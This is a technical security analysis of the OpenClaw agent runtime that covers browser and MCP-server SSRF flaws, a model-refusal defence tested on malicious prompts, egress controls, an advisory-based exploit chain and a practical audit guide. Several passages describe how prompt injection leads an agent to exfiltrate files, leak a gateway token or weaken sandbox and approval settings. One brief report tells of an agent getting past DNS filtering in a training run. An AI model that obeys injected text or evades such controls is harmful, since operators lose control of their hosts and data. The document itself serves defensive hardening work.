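OpenClaw checked the addresses that an agent asked its browser to open, but it did not reliably check where a click led. GitLab's *GHSA-vr5g-mmx7-h897* (2026) reported in April that interactions with a page could start navigation without the usual SSRF checks. OSV's *CVE-2026-41912* (2026), which appears to describe the same flaw, rates its severity 4.8 out of 10 and lists versions before 2026.4.8 as affected. In July, GitLab's *CVE-2026-53812* (2026) described a similar problem, in which an action moved the browser to a private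 address after the initial check and a later command could read the page.

A third flaw, according to Vulners' *OpenClaw*, was that the commands for selecting and closing browser tabs did not apply the SSRF policy. An agent could therefore select an open tab showing a page that the policy would have blocked.

The default setting caused a more serious problem. Despite its title, OpenClaw's *fix(security): harden browser SSRF defaults and migrate legacy key* let browsers reach private networks unless the operator chose otherwise, according to its changelog entry. This was presumably meant to help people who test websites on their own machines. In April, OSV's *GHSA-53vx-pmqw-863c* (2026) classed the permissive default as a high-severity vulnerability. According to Corgea's *OpenClaw*, version 2026.4.14 fixed it, and private access now stays off until the operator enables it. Because OpenClaw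 controls the browser over loopback, the developers also had to adjust how it checks that the browser is ready.

An operator can still allow individual hosts. The example configuration in OpenClaw's documentation turns off general access to private networks but permits `localhost`. Copying the example therefore gives the browser access to loopback. The entry has no port, so it probably covers every web service on the machine, not just the website under test.

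OpenClaw acknowledges that its browser guard is not a firewall. The guard intercepts requests that the browser reports, and it can miss these:

- later steps in a chain of redirects
- the first request from a new window
- traffic from a service worker, a script that a site leaves running in the background
- requests that a page makes after the guard has stopped watching for the effects of an action

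OpenClaw also checks the address of the page the browser ends up on. This can keep the agent from reading a forbidden page, but by then the internal server has already received the request.

Chromium can connect to a server even when the guard blocks the request, because it sometimes opens connections in advance to servers it predicts a page will need. OpenClaw tries to turn this prediction off each time it starts its own browser, but a browser that was already running may not have the setting. The runtime therefore cannot guarantee that a browser opens no connection to an unchecked address. According to OpenClaw's documentation, an operator who needs that guarantee has to isolate the browser's network or send its traffic through a proxy that enforces the policy.

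A plain fetch tool is enough to read the developer's setup notes and most other text pages. It is worth denying the browser to agents that don't need to log in, fill in forms or run a page's scripts.

### SSRF in MCP servers

When an agent uses an MCP server to fetch a page, the runtime only passes the URL to the server. The server makes the request with its own code, so the runtime's SSRF guard does not apply. The runtime could check the URL first, but the server would resolve the hostname again and follow any redirects itself.

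*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) searched 39,884 open-source MCP server repositories for SSRF, command injection, and access to files outside the intended folder. After analysing the code, it ran the suspect tools through an agent and counted a flaw only if the attacker's value reached the dangerous function and had a visible effect. It confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws. Its list of flaws with CVE numbers has 66 entries, nine of which involve SSRF, and one of those nine also involves file access.

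The 106 confirmed flaws are a minimum for the sample. Sun and colleagues could not fully test servers that depended on unavailable outside services, and they examined only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript code. They also excluded tools meant to perform a dangerous operation, such as running arbitrary commands. This exclusion is harder to apply to SSRF. One server on their list is meant to download any URL it receives, and its flaw was that it accepted internal addresses as well as public ones.

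*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) started from 53 flaws that others had already reported in 45 servers. Of these, 27 were command injection, four were DNS rebinding and three were SSRF. SSRF is a minority in both samples, though neither shows what share of URL-fetching servers have the flaw. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also lists SSRF among the conventional web flaws that affect MCP servers, but it is a survey and measures no sample.

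Shi and colleagues describe an incomplete fix to Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to Markdown. The server originally checked only that the URL was not empty. Its developers added a check that allowed only the `http` and `https` schemes and refused private host addresses. A user then pointed out that the new check was minimal and had the same gaps as the project it came from. The patched code also passes the original URL to a separate converter after the check, so nothing ensures that the converter connects to an address the check examined.

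Of 41 repaired flaws of all types in the collection, four remained exploitable after repair. Repairs took an average of 37.3 days, and unrepaired flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days.

### Relying on the model to refuse

These delays led Shi and colleagues to design SpellSmith, which leaves the vulnerable server unchanged and tries to stop the model from sending it a dangerous request. SpellSmith uses a tool's name, description and parameters to estimate which types of flaw it might have, then adds a warning to the description. Before each call, it also asks the model to reconsider whether the request is within the tool's purpose and whether the arguments look unsafe.

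The researchers tested GPT-4o on 792 malicious prompts aimed at real flaws of several types. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Warning in the tool description | Without reconsideration | With reconsideration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61 | 2.19 |
| General warning about such flaws | 21.63 | 0.67 |
| Warning about the wrong type of flaw | 9.89 | 0.17 |
| Warning chosen by SpellSmith | 6.69 | 0.04 |

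Reconsideration alone produced most of the reduction. A warning about the wrong type of flaw also worked much better than a correct but general one, which suggests that the model became more cautious overall and did not need to understand the particular flaw. That caution could also make it refuse legitimate requests, which the benchmark doesn't measure because it contains only malicious prompts.

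SpellSmith is a reasonable temporary measure for an unrepaired server, but a poor replacement for the guard. The attack rates combine all the flaw types, and SSRF is probably harder for a model to recognise than the others. Unlike a command with stray punctuation, a URL that leads to an internal server can look completely normal, because the model cannot tell from the text which address a name will resolve to or where a redirect will lead.

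The defence also does not work if another program calls the server without the added warnings. Sun and colleagues found that agents often rewrote suspicious values into harmless ones, but persistent rewording still led to their 106 confirmed flaws. They used GPT-5.4, a newer model than the one in the SpellSmith test. A model's refusals can reduce how many attempts reach a server, but the server still has to check the address itself.

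Shi and colleagues argue that code repairs are slow and require expertise, and their figures support this. For SSRF, however, the server's developer can replace a home-made check with a maintained library that follows the whole procedure. Sun and colleagues add that a list of permitted hosts works only if it is complete and the program applies it after every change to the value.

### Egress control outside the runtime

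Egress control can cover requests that bypass the runtime's guard, including those from shell commands and MCP servers. The operator can send traffic through a forward proxy (a server that makes outgoing connections on behalf of other programs) or block connections with a firewall. Each method relies on different information and has different gaps.

| Control | What it can base a decision on | What it can miss |
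|---|---|---|
| Guard inside the runtime | The tool, session, full URL, credentials and address | Code that does not call it |
| Forward proxy | The host name and address | Programs that connect directly |
| Firewall | The address and port | Differences between websites at the same address |

According to OpenClaw Playbook, a third-party guide, OpenClaw can route the normal web and WebSocket traffic of its gateway, nodes and local agents through a proxy that the operator runs. The proxy can look up a hostname, check the address and connect immediately, which leaves little time for the address to change after the check. Because the proxy, rather than the runtime's pinning, now determines the destination address, it has to classify addresses as carefully as the runtime's guard would. OpenClaw does not supply or certify the proxy.

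A program that ignores the proxy setting can still connect directly. To prevent this, the operator needs a firewall that blocks all outgoing traffic from the agent's machine or container except traffic to the proxy.

Loopback needs separate treatment because its traffic never leaves the machine, so an external firewall can't filter it. Running the agent in a container with its own network helps, since loopback inside the container leads only to the container. But if the proxy runs on the host, it must refuse requests for loopback, or the agent could reach the host's services through it.

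Podala Narasimha proposes a strict version for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. The agent's container starts with no network access. The operator then allows domain name lookups and connections to the model's address and to a gateway that controls the agent's tools. Containers that run code written by the agent normally get no outside access. The paper reports no measurements, but others can test the design.

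The operator has to permit services such as the model by name, because their addresses change. Podala Narasimha notes that the network policy built into Amazon's Kubernetes service can't filter by name, while Google's can but covers at most 50 addresses for each name. A rule that converts names to addresses is also less exact, because many unrelated websites can share one address. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an agent had got past DNS filtering during a training run, so an operator who filters by name should also block connections to every address that the permitted names don't need.

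SSRF protection and a destination allowlist solve different problems. The guard in this section keeps the developer's assistant away from internal servers but lets it contact any public website. If the assistant follows instructions on a hostile page and tries to send the developer's password file to the attacker's server, the guard allows the request because the destination is public. An allowlist would block the request unless that server was on the list.

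An allowlist of hosts would make the fetch tool almost useless for an assistant that has to read arbitrary web pages. The operator can instead have a separate agent read the public web and restrict the agent that holds private files to a few named hosts. A company agent that uses only a ticket system and a code repository can have a short allowlist from the start. If the model runs elsewhere, its address must be on every allowlist, so everything in the agent's context still goes to the model's provider.

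## How separate flaws combine, and what a sandbox contains

An attacker who bypasses one defense may gain something, such as a token or the ability to change a setting, that helps bypass another. Severity scores measure each flaw separately, so they can understate what an attacker can do with several. OpenClaw has enough public advisories to show where its flaws are concentrated and how an attacker could combine some of them.

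### What the 470 advisories measure

Suwansathit and colleagues studied the OpenClaw advisories that appeared between January 31 and April 15, 2026. They assigned each advisory to the component where the vulnerable operation takes place. For selected flaws, they also compared the code before and after the fix. A coordinated audit produced 73 advisories by February 16. Another 150 followed in the rest of February, and 247 more by mid-April.

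The table compares an early snapshot with the final total. The last column gives the change in each component's share, in percentage points.

| Component | February snapshot | April total | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) | +4.6 |
| Channel adapters | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) | +6.9 |
| Command approval | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) | −7.8 |
| Tool execution, including files and browsers | 40 (21.1%) | 69 (14.7%) | −6.4 |
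| Container boundary | 17 (8.9%) | 39 (8.3%) | −0.6 |
| Plugins and skills | 7 (3.7%) | 28 (6.0%) | +2.3 |
| Text the model reads | 5 (2.6%) | 11 (2.3%) | −0.3 |
| Host operating system | 0 | 3 (0.6%) | +0.6 |
| Connection to the model provider | 0 | 2 (0.4%) | +0.4 |
| Messages between agents | 0 | 1 (0.2%) | +0.2 |
| Total | 190 | 470 | |

Command approval had the most advisories in February. Researchers then reported 31 more flaws in it, but its share of the total fell because the counts for the gateway and the adapters grew faster. The lower share is therefore not evidence that the command parser became safer.

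The gateway has the largest number of serious flaws, with seven critical and 47 high-severity advisories, or 45% of its total. The container boundary has two critical and 14 high-severity advisories, or 41% of its total. The gateway therefore has more serious flaws than the container boundary mainly because it has more advisories overall, not because a higher proportion of them are serious.

The advisory counts depend on how closely people examined the code as well as on how weak it was. OpenClaw gained more than 200,000 stars on GitHub within weeks of its January relaunch, which drew security researchers before it had a mature process for handling reports. A component may have few advisories because it is sound or because few people reviewed it. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the low counts at the bottom of the table to those components being new, not to a lack of risk.

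Advisory totals also depend on what counts as one flaw. When developers repeat a mistake in several chat adapters, each adapter can get its own advisory, while a flaw in the shared SSRF guard may count once even though it affects every feature that uses the guard. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) cites public trackers that listed just over 100 OpenClaw advisories by April, and vendors' summaries that reached larger totals under other counting rules. The paper on the 470 advisories doesn't report how many people classified each one or how often they agreed.

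Its detailed analyses also rely partly on the February snapshot. For example, it traces 13 of 35 channel advisories to changeable identity fields but does not sort the 84 later ones by cause, so dividing 13 by the April total of 119 would give a meaningless percentage. The table is a reasonable guide to where a reviewer should start, but it can't show which component is most likely to fail.

### Three trust decisions that fitted together

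Flaws form a chain when each one gives the attacker something that a later one requires. Let S₀ be the set of things the attacker has at the start, such as the ability to put text on a web page. Let N(f) be what flaw f needs and G(f) what it provides. The flaws f₁, …, fₙ form a chain if, for every i:

N(fᵢ) ⊆ S₀ ∪ G(f₁) ∪ … ∪ G(fᵢ₋₁)

A repair breaks the chain only if it removes something that a later flaw needs and that the attacker cannot get another way.

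Suwansathit and colleagues reconstructed such a chain from OpenClaw patches. It depended on three decisions about trust:

1. Some tools accepted a gateway address from the model, and the runtime connected to that address without checking it.
2. The connection carried the runtime's own gateway token, so the server at the other end received it.
3. Someone holding the token could change a node's approval settings through the route for ordinary node commands, and so permit commands that the operator had never approved.

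Each decision is understandable on its own. An operator may have more than one gateway, a gateway normally expects a token, and it seems natural to let someone who is allowed to run commands also manage command approval. Together, the decisions could let a manipulated model run commands on the host, starting with one tool call. CVE-2026-25253 involved a similar leak, except that a link supplied the address to the Control UI.

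OpenClaw has changed all three decisions.

| Decision | Repair | Effect of this repair alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accept an address from the model | Tools accept only loopback on the gateway's configured port, or the remote gateway that the operator configured. | Breaks the chain, because the attacker's server never receives a connection. |
| Attach the stored token | A caller that supplies a different address must also supply a credential. | Breaks the chain, because the attacker's server receives no stored token. |
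| Let the token's holder change approval settings | The gateway refuses such changes when they arrive as ordinary node commands. | Closes one route, but a token with enough authority can use another. |

OpenClaw added the address check in version 2026.2.14, according to OSV's *GHSA-g6q9-8fvw-f7rf* (2026). Suwansathit and colleagues leave out the earlier change to the token, which appears in OpenClaw's documentation for version 2026.2.3. After that change, the runtime stops with an error if a caller overrides the address without giving a token or password. OpenClaw's description of the patch mentions an exception for local addresses, but the final code and tests require explicit credentials for every override.

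The middle link of the published chain was therefore already broken before the address check existed. The OSV advisory fits this history, since it covers versions up to 2026.2.13 and describes unwanted connections and limited network probing, not a stolen token.

The token rule is the more robust of the two repairs that break the chain, because it still protects the token if the address check misses a case. But developers have to apply it on every route. In July 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) reported that OpenClaw's message-forwarding code could send gateway credentials to an address chosen by the model. The address had to be on loopback, so an attacker would also have needed a program listening there.

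The change to approval settings is weaker on its own. OpenClaw's *fix(gateway): block node.invoke exec approvals* removes the settings from the ordinary command route and directs callers to dedicated approval functions. Its test confirms that a connection with write scope can no longer use the old route. But a stolen token might carry administrator scope, and until version 2026.3.12 a backend client with the shared token could claim that scope.

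Before version 2026.2.14, a client with write scope could also bypass command approval without changing any settings. According to GCVE's *GHSA-GV46-4XFQ-JV58* (2026), the gateway passed the client's parameters to the node without removing internal fields that marked a command as approved, and the node skipped the approval check when it received those fields. The gateway now removes the fields and restores them only if it finds a matching approval record. It also ties each approval to the device that requested it and forwards only parameters on an allowlist.

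### Matching the chain to its advisories

The first part of the chain is CVE-2026-26322. Suwansathit and colleagues identify it as GHSA-g8p2, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) links the patch they cite to GHSA-g6q9. GitLab lists GHSA-g8p2 as the advisory for the Control UI flaw, CVE-2026-25253.

The paper's advisory number for the approval settings is also doubtful. The paper cites GHSA-gv46, but that advisory describes the false approval fields, and none of the four patches it lists is the one the paper analyses. GHSA-gv46 is also rated critical, whereas the paper describes every flaw in the chain as moderate or high. The patches support the paper's account of the three trust decisions, but an operator who searches for its two advisory numbers will find different flaws.

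Suwansathit and colleagues call the chain "unauthenticated", which is true only in the narrow sense that an attacker who could make the model call the tool through an injected instruction might not need an account. According to OSV, the caller must be able to invoke the affected tools, which strangers on the internet normally cannot do. After stealing the token, the attacker would also need a route to the gateway, usually over loopback. The argument for the chain is sound but based on code, and the paper reports no test of the complete sequence.

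OpenClaw's maintainers have themselves described another combination. GitLab's *GHSA-943q-mwmv-hhvh* (2026) reports that the gateway's web route for tools let an authenticated caller start and control agent sessions, and that some clients could approve requests for risky tools with too little user involvement. An agent started through the web route could then do more damage if its requests were approved automatically.

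### One policy boundary or several layers

Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that OpenClaw should rely on one policy boundary between components instead of separate checks throughout the code. Each request crossing the boundary would carry a record of whether it came from an agent, an operator or another session, and the boundary would check whether that source may run the requested command with the given parameters.

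A flaw in the chat command for answering approval requests is a good argument for this design. The gateway required approval scope when a client answered a request directly. But according to GitLab, a client with only write scope could type the answer as a chat message, and the chat code would submit it through an internal client with higher privileges. Version 2026.2.2, which Miggo's *GHSA-mqpw-46fh-299h* lists as the fix, added the missing scope check to the chat command. A shared boundary that received the original caller's scopes would have refused the request on either route, so developers would not have had to remember a separate check for chat.

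The same boundary would have handled only part of the three-part chain. It could have stopped a connection with write scope from changing approval settings. It might not have checked the outgoing connection that leaked the token, because that connection was not a command to a node. Once the attacker returned with the stolen but valid operator token, the boundary would have classified his requests as an operator's, because that credential establishes where a request comes from.

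A flaw in one boundary can also expose everything behind it. In April 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) reported that OpenClaw's guard on configuration changes requested by the model did not cover several settings that only operators should change, including those for the sandbox, SSRF protection, gateway authentication, plugins and MCP servers. A manipulated model with access to the owner's `gateway` tool could therefore weaken several defences. In May, GitLab's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) reported a second failure in the guard, an outdated denylist.

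Having a single guard made the repair simpler, because developers had to replace only one list. But the two advisories show why the other defences should not depend entirely on that guard.

A small calculation illustrates the value of independence. Suppose each of two layers misses a fraction q of attacks, and a fault they share disables both in a fraction c of cases. The fraction of attacks that get through is:

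c + (1 − c)q²

If q is 10% and the layers share no faults, 1% of attacks get through. If c is 5%, about 6% get through, so the shared fault removes more than half of the second layer's benefit. These numbers are only an illustration, because real attackers look for the cases that a guard misses.

Two checks that run in the same process and read the same configuration file are likely to share faults. Layers are more independent when different programs enforce them and no single credential can change them all. Podala Narasimha's design for Kubernetes has such layers and also sends every tool call through one gateway. The agent has no network route to the Kubernetes control server. If it reached that server anyway with a stolen token for an agent account, a separate rule there would still block it from deleting a workload or reducing it to zero running copies. The rule applies only to agent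 accounts, so it would not stop anyone using a stolen administrator credential.

A runtime should combine the two approaches by making each kind of decision in one shared function, so that a new route cannot omit the check, and by running inside limits that the function cannot change. Suwansathit and colleagues similarly recommend that the sandbox validate its own settings, so that damage stays limited even if an attacker has already compromised the configuration.

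### What a container limits

A container runs ordinary processes under restrictions enforced by the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. The protection depends on what the operator shares with the container, as the table shows.

| Restriction | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate file system | Access to the host's files | Folders that the operator mounts, which means makes available inside the container |
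| Separate network | Direct access to the host's loopback services | Every destination that the container's network rules permit |
| Filter on system calls | Requests to the kernel that the program rarely needs | Kernel flaws that a permitted request can trigger |
| Resource limits | Use of memory, processor time and disk space | Charges and load on outside services |

Suppose the developer runs her tests in a container and mounts her project folder there with write access. A harmful test can't read her email, but it can change a build script in the project. If she later runs that script outside the container, it runs with her full permissions. She could reduce this risk by mounting a copy of the project and reviewing the changes before copying them back.

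Credentials need the same care as folders. A remote service will accept an access token whether it is sent from inside or outside the container. Podala Narasimha's example sandbox therefore contains no Kubernetes token. It also runs without administrator rights, keeps its system files read-only and lasts for one session. A container that several users share over time could carry one user's data, or an attacker's changes, into another user's session.

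All containers on a machine normally share its kernel, so one kernel flaw can be enough to let a program escape. Podala Narasimha suggests two stronger options, gVisor and Kata Containers. gVisor places a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. This exposes less of the host's kernel but slows programs that make many system calls. Kata Containers gives each workload a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Both make escapes through the kernel harder, but neither protects a folder or token that the operator has deliberately put inside the sandbox.

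### When container settings go unchecked

In February 2026, OpenClaw fixed a flaw, GHSA-w235-x559-36mg, in how it created Docker containers. OpenClaw had been copying folder and network settings from its configuration into the Docker command without checking them. The code was written as if only the operator could choose these settings, but according to Suwansathit and colleagues, a malicious plugin or an agent able to write to the configuration could have supplied them too.

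The most dangerous setting was a mount that exposed Docker's control socket, through which programs send Docker commands. A process that can use this socket can escape its container by telling Docker to start a new one with access to the host's files. Other settings could join the container to the host's network or turn off the kernel's security profiles. None of this required a flaw in Docker, because Docker supports all of these settings.

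The repair added 691 lines and removed six. Its new 208-line validation module rejects mounts of listed system folders and of Docker's control socket. It also rejects any folder that contains one of these paths, since mounting that folder would expose the same files. Before comparing paths, the module simplifies them and follows symbolic links where necessary. Suwansathit and colleagues also recommend giving the container no network access by default and refusing any request to turn off the security profiles.

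The module's list of forbidden paths is another denylist. The version that Suwansathit and colleagues print covers system locations but not an ordinary user's home folder, which may contain private keys and browser data. An allowlist of project folders for each agent would be safer.

Even so, this validation is a useful second layer. When the guard on configuration changes failed in April, a manipulated model could alter the sandbox's policy, but the February repair should still have rejected a mount of Docker's control socket. It could not have helped if the altered policy had turned the container off.

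A correct configuration also has to reach the running container. OpenClaw reuses a container if the hash of its settings hasn't changed. According to GitLab, an earlier version sorted some lists before computing the hash, so OpenClaw could keep using the old container if an operator changed only the order of the DNS servers or mounts. The practical risk was small, but after changing a security setting, recreating the container is safer than assuming the change has taken effect.

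### Why the sandbox does not contain a stolen operator token

A sandbox restricts only those who cannot change its settings. An agent may be unable to escape its container, but an operator can move the agent's commands to the host by editing one setting. An attacker who has stolen the operator's token can make the same edit through the control plane, without attacking the container.

The Hacker News reports that the token stolen through CVE-2026-25253 carried the scopes for administration and approvals. Its holder could turn off the confirmation prompts and then make the agent run commands on the gateway's machine instead of in Docker. Mav Levin, the depthfirst researcher who found the flaw, told the outlet that the prompts and the sandbox were designed to contain a model misled by prompt injection. They did not limit the damage from a stolen token, though users might expect them to.

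Better container software would not have changed the outcome, because the attacker never had to escape. Nor would a stricter sandbox policy, if the same token could replace it. The defences that do help reduce what one credential can change:

- Use a token with narrow scopes for everyday work, and keep the administrator credential off the devices and services that don't need it.
- Require a separate login to change approval or sandbox settings. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend a separate protocol, with stricter requirements, for remote changes to approval policy.
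- Store the settings that define the sandbox under another operating-system account, so the gateway can read them but cannot write to them.
- Run the gateway itself in a virtual machine that it has no means of reconfiguring.

The virtual machine gives the rest of the computer the strongest protection, because even a full administrator of OpenClaw has no control over the virtual machine's boundary. It is also the simplest option for a single user to reason about, though it uses some memory and makes local files less convenient to access. An attacker would still control everything inside, including the chat accounts, model keys and documents the owner had given the assistant.

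## Auditing an installed runtime

A gateway's operator usually can't fix its code, but can update it, correct its settings and test its security controls. The operator first needs an inventory of gateways, because an audit of one would miss another that a colleague started on a laptop.

### Taking the inventory

Li and colleagues cite reports of more than 500,000 OpenClaw instances on the internet, over 15,000 of which could be taken over through known flaws. The figures are second-hand, but so many owners are unlikely to have left their gateways open knowingly. A company should therefore search its own machines and networks for OpenClaw instead of relying on staff to mention it.

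The next thing to check is the OpenClaw version, because no setting can make up for a missing fix. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counted 602 OpenClaw advisories by mid-year. Of the 446 whose code it could examine, 217 appeared on or after April 1, so a gateway not updated since March probably lacks many fixes. The auditor has to check the OpenClaw version herself. OpenClaw's *Security audit checks*, a catalogue of the most common findings, includes a warning about an outdated version of Node.js, the program that runs OpenClaw, but none about an outdated version of OpenClaw.

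| Item | What to record | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | Every gateway and node, with its owner | Running processes, containers, and folders named `.openclaw` |
| Versions | OpenClaw, and the Node.js that runs the gateway | Each machine |
| Listeners | Every open port, its address and its authentication | The machine itself, then a scan from another machine |
| Credentials | Gateway secrets, chat accounts, model keys and webhook tokens | The configuration, the `credentials` folder, each agent's folder and the environment |
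| Paired devices | Owner, role and scopes | The gateway's pairing records |
| Senders | Everyone who can message each agent | The configuration and the stored pairing approvals |
| Tools | What each agent can call, with and without a sandbox | The configuration, then a trial request |
| Stored approvals | Every "allow always" rule | The approvals file on each machine that runs commands |
| Plugins and skills | Source, exact version and who can edit the files | The installation records and skill folders |
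| Outgoing routes | Proxies, permitted hosts and MCP servers | The configuration and the firewall |

The configuration doesn't list every approved sender, because OpenClaw also accepts senders whose approvals it has stored from pairing. The auditor should also list scheduled jobs, which keep running after the conversation that created them ends, and any accounts the agent's browser is signed in to. For each agent, she should note who can write text that it reads, for example by sending email, because those people can attempt a prompt injection.

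### What the automated audit checks

The command `openclaw security audit` compares an installation's settings and file permissions with a list of known problems. Each finding has a severity, an identifier whose prefix shows the finding's category, and usually the name of the setting to change. OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* recommends running the command after any configuration change and before opening the gateway to a network.

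| Prefix | What the checks cover | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| `fs` | Files and folders | Dropbox or iCloud copies the folder that holds the gateway's secrets. |
| `gateway` | Listening address and authentication | The gateway accepts remote connections without a shared secret. |
| `hooks`, `browser`, `sandbox`, `tools.exec` | Individual features | The webhook token also unlocks the gateway. |
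| `plugins`, `skills` | Installed extensions | A plugin's files differ from the recorded version. |
| `channels` | Chat senders | Anyone can send the bot a direct message. |
| `security.exposure` | Who can reach which tools | Members of an open group can reach the shell. |
| `security.trust_model` | Signs of shared use | Several people appear to use a personal gateway. |

The `security.exposure` findings are the most useful because they identify combinations of settings that may be harmless separately. An open chat group does little damage if the agent can only answer questions about opening hours, and a shell tool may be acceptable if only the owner can message the agent. Together, they let a stranger ask the agent to run a shell command. The audit raises a critical finding if open chats can reach the tools for updates, automation or plugin management. It also reports open chats that can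 reach command or file tools without a sandbox or a restriction to the workspace.

According to OpenClaw's *Security CLI*, the plain audit doesn't load plugin code. The `--deep` option also tries to connect to the live gateway, scans the source code of plugins and skills, and runs security checks that plugins supply. A malicious plugin could supply a check that always passes. The source scan examines at most 500 files per plugin or skill and skips files larger than 1 MiB, though OpenClaw warns if the scan stopped early. The connection test can't replace a scan from outside, because a connection from the gateway's own machine doesn't show what the firewall lets through.

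The `--fix` option tightens file permissions and switches common open-group policies to allowlists. It doesn't replace secrets, disable tools, change the gateway's listening address or remove plugins. These limits are sensible because a program can't determine which remote users or tools the owner needs. The group policy change still needs review. For WhatsApp, it can fill the new group allowlist from the stored list of approved senders, so people whom the owner approved for direct messages may gain access to groups.

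Operators can suppress findings they have accepted. OpenClaw then adds to the report a notice that nobody can suppress, and keeps the suppressed findings in the JSON output. An auditor should read them there, because an agent that can run commands without approval could have added the suppression.

### ClawKeeper's audit

*ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) describes a third-party security framework whose audit module also checks for exposed ports, weak file permissions and missing authentication. For each finding, the module gives the evidence and, where possible, a repair command. It also tells the user to rerun the audit afterwards and calculates an overall score.

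In the ClawKeeper example, an installation scores 83 out of 100 and has a high-severity finding about the gateway's listening address. The address was set to `loopback`, and ClawKeeper flagged it because it was not the explicit address 127.0.0.1. OpenClaw treats `loopback` as the safe default, so the finding looks like a false alarm. The score is a poor guide to urgency because one open route to the shell can matter more than a dozen correct file permissions.

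ClawKeeper's automatic repair goes further than OpenClaw's. It can change the gateway's listening address, which could disconnect remote users, and it writes safety rules into `AGENTS.md`, a file of instructions for the model. The model may ignore those rules, so an auditor shouldn't count them as enforcement. A more useful addition is a set of cryptographic hashes of `openclaw.json`, `AGENTS.md` and `SOUL.md` (another of the agent's core files), which reveals later changes to those files. The operator should keep a copy of the hashes on another machine, where someone who edits the files can't also replace it.

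Liu and colleagues report that ClawKeeper detected threats such as misconfigurations in 17 of 20 tests (85%), compared with 13 (65%) for the best rival. All the tests came from the researchers' own benchmark. The rivals did not include OpenClaw's built-in audit, so the results don't show whether an operator who already runs that audit would gain much from ClawKeeper.

### Settings that look safe

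Some settings appear to restrict an agent but have no such effect. Operators can easily miss them because nothing fails.

| Setting | What an operator may expect | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Docker options for the sandbox, with sandbox mode off | Commands run in a container. | Commands normally run on the gateway's machine. |
| A global `minimal` tool profile, with a different profile for one agent | Every agent has few tools. | That agent gets the tools in its own profile. |
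| `rm *` in the denylist for node commands | Nodes refuse to delete files. | Nothing matches, because the list compares exact command names such as `system.run`. |
| `commands.restart=false` | The agent can't administer the gateway. | It can't restart the gateway, but this setting doesn't block updates or configuration changes. |
| An empty list of permitted addresses for files that API callers attach by URL | OpenClaw fetches no files. | OpenClaw treats the list as unset. |
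| `gateway.remote.token` | The local gateway requires this token. | This is a token for a client to send, and it doesn't protect the local gateway. |

The first row depends on a second setting. When sandbox mode is off, OpenClaw runs commands on the gateway's machine if the operator leaves the execution location on automatic, but refuses to run them if she explicitly selects the sandbox. The explicit choice is better because the operator can notice the mistake as soon as a command fails.

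The catalogue includes findings for only the first three rows. A trial request is a more general check. To test the sandbox, for example, an operator can ask the agent to print the machine's name, then compare it with the gateway machine's name.

### Five findings at a veterinary practice

Suppose a veterinary practice runs one gateway on an office server, without a sandbox or approval prompts. A reception agent answers a Telegram group, and a second agent reads the practice's email. The owner's Mac is a paired node, and the practice's accountant has an account on the server. Clients in the waiting room share the office Wi-Fi. The table ranks five findings by who can reach each flaw and what it lets them do.

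| Rank | Finding | Audit severity | Who can reach it | What it grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Telegram group policy is open, and the reception agent has a shell. | Critical | Anyone in a group with the bot | Commands on the server |
| 2 | The email agent has the `coding` profile despite a global `minimal` profile. | Warning | Anyone who can send an email, if the model follows injected text | Commands on the server |
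| 3 | The gateway listens on the office network with a ten-character password. | Warning | Anyone on the Wi-Fi who guesses the password | Full operator access |
| 4 | Every account on the server can read the configuration file. | Critical | The accountant | The password, and so full operator access |
| 5 | The denylist for the Mac contains a pattern that matches nothing. | Warning | People who can already command the Mac | No new access, but a limit the owner expected is missing |

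Sorting by the audit's severity would put the accountant's access ahead of the email agent, because the audit can't detect that one trusted person has the extra account or that the email agent reads strangers' messages. OpenClaw's recommended order starts with open chats that have tools, followed by network exposure, remote browser control, file permissions and plugins. That is a sensible default, but it doesn't cover the email agent, which only the owner can message.

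The password could arguably rank second, because operator access normally grants more than a shell. The difference is small here, because the shell runs under the gateway's account and whoever controls the shell can read the password in the configuration file.

The owner should make the repairs in a slightly different order from the ranking. She should first correct the file permissions, which takes seconds with `--fix`, so that the accountant can't read the new password too. Next, she should close the Telegram group and restrict the email agent. She should then replace the password, because someone with access to the shell may already have read the old one.

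| Finding | Repair | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram group | Switch to an allowlist of staff IDs, and deny `group:runtime` to the reception agent. | Mention the bot from an unlisted account and check that no run starts. Then ask from a listed account for a command that prints the date. |
| Email agent | Remove its `coding` profile and add only the email tools it needs. | As the owner, ask it to print the date with a shell command. |
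| Gateway password | Return to loopback and use a random token. | Try to connect from the waiting room, then try the old password on the server. |
| Configuration file | Let `--fix` restrict it to the gateway's account. | Try to open it from the accountant's account. |
| Mac denylist | Deny `system.run`, or use the Mac's own approval rules if some commands must still work. | Request a harmless command that the new rule should refuse. |

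A direct request from the owner is a better test of the email agent than a fake malicious email, because the model might refuse to follow the email even if the shell were still available, and the test would appear to pass. Rerunning the audit confirms that the settings have changed, but only these trials show that the guards enforce them.

### Triage against the trust model

An auditor may also find something that looks like a vulnerability in OpenClaw itself. The project judges vulnerability reports by its trust model, which assumes one trusted operator or team per gateway. A prompt injection, for example, counts as a vulnerability only if it gets past a policy, authentication or the sandbox.

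| Report | Project's position | What an affected operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Text on a web page makes the agent use a tool it was allowed to use. | Intended | Remove the tool or add a sandbox. |
| One teammate can read another's session. | Intended | Use separate gateways. |
| The model can read quoted messages from people who are not on the allowlist. | A matter for stricter settings | Set `contextVisibility` to `allowlist`. |
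| A gateway that listens only on loopback lacks a header that enforces HTTPS. | No action | Nothing |
| The model can change protected settings through the owner's session. | Vulnerability, high severity | Update. |
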